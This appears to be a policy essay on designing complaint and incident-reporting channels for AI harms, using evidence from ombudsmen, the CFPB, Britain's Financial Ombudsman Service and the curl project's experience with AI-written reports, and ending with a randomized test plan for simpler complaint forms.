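AI assistants have begun to point people to complaint bodies without anyone planning it. The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264, and the office thinks AI tools caused part of the rise. Inquiries rose by only 19%, from 415 to 492. The office opened about six more inquiries for every 100 additional complaints, compared with about 18 for every 100 complaints the year before. Many of the additional complainants may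 have come to the wrong body, or the staff may not have had time to open more inquiries.

### Compliance costs: a short first report

A first report needs to state what happened, roughly when, and which organisation or product was involved. Contact details help, if the person is willing to give them. Staff can ask for more once they decide the case deserves it. The EU already lets companies send an incomplete first report of a serious incident, and it is hard to see why a victim should have to provide more at the outset than a company.

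The best evidence for shorter forms is the Federal Trade Commission's redesigned complaint site. After the redesign, completed complaints rose and more people named the company responsible, but other changes to the site may also have contributed to these gains.

People who struggle with any form may need to report by phone or have someone fill it in for them. In Pennsylvania, help with food-stamp applications worked better than information alone but cost more per person enrolled. It is unclear whether help would have as large an effect on reports of harm, since people may gain nothing by reporting.

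An emergency-room study described by Wei and Heim provides some evidence for accepting reports from people without technical knowledge. Healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also helped to identify them. If an AI note-taking tool falsely records that a patient has a drug habit, the patient may be the only person who knows the record is wrong.

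### Psychological costs: protection, company and an answer

An anonymous inbox lets staff reply to reporters without knowing who they are, so reporters don't have to choose between their own safety and a useful investigation. The EU's whistleblower tool has such an inbox, but its effect on reporting is unknown because there are no published usage figures. Anonymity also helps less when only a few people could have written the report.

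The risk of a penalty gives people who caused a problem a further reason not to report it. Wei and Heim point out that a voluntary system meant for learning will not work if these people expect a fine for using it. They suggest separate systems, one for learning from mistakes and another through which citizens' complaints can lead to audits. An engineer who misconfigured a safety filter might use the first if it clearly promises leniency, except for deliberate wrongdoing.

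A union, charity or other representative body can file for people who do not want to face an institution alone. It can also combine ten workers' accounts so that none of them stands out. Representatives can bring in many complaints. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Excluding car finance disputes, paid representatives such as claims management companies brought 35% of its cases in 2024/25, according to its *Charging professional representatives* (2026).

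Feedback is the natural remedy for the belief that nothing will happen after a report. The surveys of people who stayed silent are a good reason to try it, but they don't measure how many would report if they expected an answer. An overseer could learn more by sending detailed outcomes to a random half of complainants and comparing how many in each half later report again or refer someone else.

### Cheap reports and few readers

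The main objection to making reporting easier is that overseers lack the staff to handle more reports. Every report takes time to read, whether or not it is sound. If reporting takes almost no effort, weak reports will multiply, serious ones will wait behind them, and tired staff will start to assume that the next one is nonsense. The number of complaints will then depend more on who has the best software than on who has suffered harm.

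*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates advanced models under the AI Act had 36 staff in July 2026. Other officials may deal with complaints, so this is only a rough guide to capacity. Suppose 10,000 complaints arrive in a year and each employee works 1,600 hours. Reading them all would occupy fewer than two employees at 15 minutes per complaint, but about 19, more than half the unit, at three hours each.

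Three hours is plausible for a long document full of legal claims. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) has seen paid representatives use AI to answer a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages that included multiple inaccuracies. From a small early sample, it estimates that AI contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. AI made some of those replies clearer, but others cited laws or past decisions that did not exist, and case handlers had to check them.

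HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* also describes letters to British hospital trusts that run to dozens of pages and contain invented information. CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* reports that staff in schools, hospitals and public bodies spend disproportionate time on such letters. Australia's financial complaints authority received over 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23% on a year earlier. The authority said in Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* that some AI-written complaints rely on legal arguments that do not apply in Australia.

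These accounts come from the organisations that have to answer the letters. A complaint that cites an invented court case takes longer to handle, but the patient who sent it may still have received bad treatment.

### A software project's two floods

Curl, a free tool for transferring data, is part of most phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written in detail about how AI has affected the reports of security flaws that the project receives.

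The first surge of reports to curl was mostly invalid. Curl had paid rewards for confirmed flaws since 2019, and in earlier years more than 15% of submissions were real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, according to Stenberg in *The pressure*. Curl asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. LWN, a news site on free software, reports that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it, and that banned users could open a new account the next day. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

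The second surge brought better reports. When curl returned to its old reporting platform in March, the number of reports had doubled and the share confirmed was back at 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of Stenberg's account. Ending the rewards probably deterred some people who had sent weak reports in the hope of payment. But an informal poll found the same trend at dozens of other projects, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement.

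More accurate reports meant more work. If 100 reports describe five real flaws and 200 describe 30, there are six times as many flaws to fix. Many of the other reports were useful too, since about 43% of those received earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026). By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day.

The curl project closed its security channel for all of July 2026, except to customers with paid support contracts (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). The risk became clearer in September, when a researcher at Anthropic used an AI scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. Curl's team confirmed it within hours. If the same report had been ready in early July, the team would not have read it until August.

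Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post less serious flaws on a public tracker, where anyone can help to assess them. According to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments*, over 90% of past submissions could quickly be classed as less serious. An AI regulator can copy this quick first judgement of severity, but it cannot ask strangers to assess a victim's private complaint. It should also expect that filtering out junk will not be enough if it starts to receive large numbers of sound reports.

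### Two agencies that made complaining harder

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes complaints to companies for a response. Complaints about credit reports rose from roughly 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025, according to Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026). By then they made up 88% of the total (Orrick (2026)). The CFPB blames credit repair businesses, influencers and AI tools, among other causes.

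In February 2026 the agency added three pages before its complaint form that tell people to dispute errors with the credit reporting company first (Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026)). Consumer advocates at NCLC (2026) objected that people with complaints about mortgages or debt collectors also see these warnings. By June the agency also required anyone opening an online account to verify an email address and a mobile number.

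Complaints continued to rise. American Default's *CFPB Consumer Complaint Volume*, a private tracker of the agency's data, shows 541,194 complaints in January, 496,920 in February and 662,917 in May. February's total was lower only because the month is shorter. The daily average rose from about 17,500 in January to 17,700 in February and 21,400 in May. There is no comparison group to show whether the warnings slowed the growth.

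The totals also don't show which kinds of complaints the agency received. Three pages of warnings barely slow down a credit repair firm's software, but a worried borrower may read them and leave. If that happened, the agency would have lost some of the complaints it wanted to receive without deterring the ones it didn't want.

At least some of the complaints in the initial surge had merit. In 2025 the three big credit reporting companies closed 2.1 million complaints with some non-monetary relief, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Companies had applied that category inconsistently, so the figure is rough, but it equals more than a third of the year's credit reporting complaints. In November 2026, News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) reported that complaints were up and fewer consumers were getting relief. Weaker complaints, stricter rules or fewer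 staff could explain the drop in relief. The agency has proposed cutting its consumer response team to 40% below its early-2025 level, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

From April 2025, Britain's financial ombudsman charged paid representatives £250 for each case after their first ten each year, and refunded £175 if the complaint succeeded. Consumers who complained directly still paid nothing. Paid representatives also had to use a form that required more information at the start.

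| Excluding car finance commission cases | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from paid representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| Share upheld | 25% | 37% (first three quarters) |
| Other cases | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Share of direct cases upheld | 35% | 30% (first three quarters) |

The ombudsman concludes that quality rose and access did not suffer. The claim about quality is well supported, since representatives abandoned 19% of their cases in the earlier year and 1% in the later one, although many of the newer cases are still open.

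The second half is doubtful. Applying the upheld shares to all cases suggests that successful complaints through representatives fell from about 21,000 to 2,600. Leaving out withdrawn and abandoned cases would lower both figures but still imply a fall of more than 80%. The extra direct cases did not obviously make up for the loss, since a smaller share of them succeeded. Some of the missing complaints may have been about problems that firms had since fixed, and representatives may have rushed to file cases before the fee began.

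The ombudsman also relies on surveys in which the profile of its users barely changed, apart from a rise in people who were in lower social grades or not working. But the surveys asked whether people had ever complained to the ombudsman. Someone who complained in 2019 still counts as a user in 2025, so a sudden loss of poorer complainants would hardly affect the results.

Representatives said the fee made them drop lower-value cases. Such cases would be important to keep in AI reporting, because a harm that is small for each person can affect thousands. If an AI regulator charges commercial filers, it should exempt charities and unions, and allow one low-fee filing on behalf of many people.

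### Ways to sort reports, and whom they miss

An overseer can raise the cost of sending a report or lower the cost of reading it. The table compares the usual methods.

| Method | What it does well | Whom it may miss or deter |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by danger after arrival | Gets urgent reports read first | People who describe a serious harm in mild or unusual words |
| Grouping duplicates | Lets one investigation cover many reports | People whose case differs from the rest of the group |
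| Reading a random sample | Measures common problems cheaply | Anyone with a rare problem |
| Reputation scores | Ranks people who report often | First-time reporters, including most victims |
| Deposits or fees | Discourages speculative commercial claims | People with little money or a small claim |
| Identity checks | Makes fake accounts harder to open | Whistleblowers, and people without a phone of their own |

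The first three keep reporting open, so an overseer should try them before the others. Software can do the initial sorting, but the Financial Ombudsman Service warns that rigid automated triage of complaints could filter out complex or unusual vulnerabilities. Staff should therefore read a random sample of the reports the software ranks lowest. If they read 300 and none is serious, the share of serious reports in the low-ranked group is probably below 1%. In a group of 10,000, that could still mean up to 100 serious reports, so the sample may need to be larger.

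Grouping reports by product, organisation and date works best. Grouping by wording has become risky because AI-written complaints tend to follow a rigid format and repeat similar phrases, according to Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026). People with different grievances might therefore send letters that look like duplicates. The overseer should also record how many duplicates it receives, since repeat reports can help it estimate how many incidents nobody reported.

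Reputation systems suit people who report for a living. Even where such people report, Stenberg found that the platform's reputation scores and settings did not keep out the junk, and most of curl's reports come from people who have never reported to the project before. A person harmed by an AI system may only ever file one report. Scores could still help with organisations that file often, if a low score only means that their reports are read later.

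Curl considered charging an entry fee but decided against it. Collecting fees from people in many countries is awkward, refunds create work, and some people with genuine findings would not pay. Identity checks raise similar problems. The CFPB has considered limiting the number of complaints from one phone number or internet address, according to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*. Such a limit could block people who share a connection in a shelter or library, and a determined business could get around it by buying more numbers or addresses.

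### AI that helps people complain

AI has weakened the ordeal argument further, because staff can no longer learn much about a case from the effort that seems to have gone into writing it up. If a regulator demands three pages of legal reasoning, a person with a chatbot can produce them in a minute, so the requirement mainly stops people who do not use one. It is still better to ask for evidence that a real incident leaves behind, such as a rejection email. People can forge that too, so staff should check important items against the company's logs.

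The same tools can help people who were previously excluded. The Financial Ombudsman Service and Ombudsman Western Australia both see benefits for vulnerable complainants who have trouble putting a complaint into words, and the Financial Ombudsman Service also includes people facing language barriers. Ireland's Office of the Ombudsman's *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence* accepts AI for organising thoughts or fixing grammar, but says a simple description in the person's own words is most useful.

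An overseer could build that preference into its own assistant. The assistant would ask what happened, one question at a time, and turn the answers into a half-page summary for the person to correct. Staff would receive the summary with the original answers attached. Limiting the length of the first report and keeping attachments separate would control 200-page submissions, and nobody would have to guess who used AI.

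Assistants would still leave some people out. A job applicant who never suspects that software rejected her has no reason to use one. An engineer's contract may forbid her from pasting confidential test results into a chatbot. A mother may not want to describe her son's self-harm to another machine, and a user with a complaint about OpenAI may not want to draft it in ChatGPT. People without a smartphone or a private place to use one need a phone line, a local office or a charity worker.

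### When to stop asking for reports

The first few reports of a fault may reveal a problem no inspector had thought to look for. The five-hundredth report of the same fault adds little, and by then the overseer should be asking the company for its logs. If a tool wrongly rejected people because of their accents, for example, the vendor can probably use its logs to find everyone affected faster than a complaints office can collect their complaints.

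Inspections are needed from the start to find harms that people cannot detect, because an easier form will only increase complaints about harms they can notice. If a group uses the system heavily but never complains, a survey can show whether its members were not harmed, did not recognise the harm or gave up trying to report it.

Company data also have limits. People must check the alerts from automated monitors, and Sidhu and colleagues expect that as systems grow, it will become harder to catch incidents without overloading those people. Companies also decide what their monitors look for. An overseer should therefore reserve a fixed share of staff time for its own inspections, so that complaints don't take up that time in a busy month.

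### A test plan

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether to stop asking complainants for the name of the AI tool. It could proceed as follows:

1. For three months, record how many people visit, start and finish the form, who they are as far as they choose to say, how many complaints are sound, how serious those are, and how long staff spend on them. Keep definitions fixed. The CFPB, for instance, now counts a complaint as backlog only after 30 days, so its old and new backlogs are not comparable.
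2. Inspect a random sample of decisions before and during the test, in case the harm itself changes.
3. Show each visitor the old or the new form at random. For a phone line or a notice to applicants, start in some districts earlier than in others and draw lots for the order.
4. Have staff judge whether complaints are sound without knowing which form they came from. A colleague can first copy the complaints into a common layout.
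5. Count complaints to neighbouring agencies too, because a rise in one place may be a fall in another.
6. Compare who reported and what staff found, and decide beforehand what result would lead the regulator to withdraw the new form.

If 11% of visitors finish the old form, the test needs about 1,900 visitors per form for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 14%. If 30% of complaints are sound on either form, it needs about 7,000 visitors per form for the same chance of detecting the matching rise in sound complaints. New York's hiring-tool channel received two complaints in two years, so the city could not run such a test there. It could instead show different rejection notices to a few hundred recruited job seekers and count how many find the form.

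Suppose the old form brings in 200 complaints, of which 60 are valid, and the new one brings in 320, of which 80 are valid. The new form brings in 20 more valid complaints, but a manager who looks only at the share that are valid would reject it, because that share has fallen from 30% to 25%. If each complaint takes half an hour to read, the 120 additional complaints take 60 hours, or three hours for each additional valid one.

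The regulator can compare that with its inspections. If an inspector finds a wrong decision every two hours, the 60 hours might be better spent inspecting. The new form could still be worth keeping if the extra complaints came from people who had never reported, or described a harm inspectors were not checking for.
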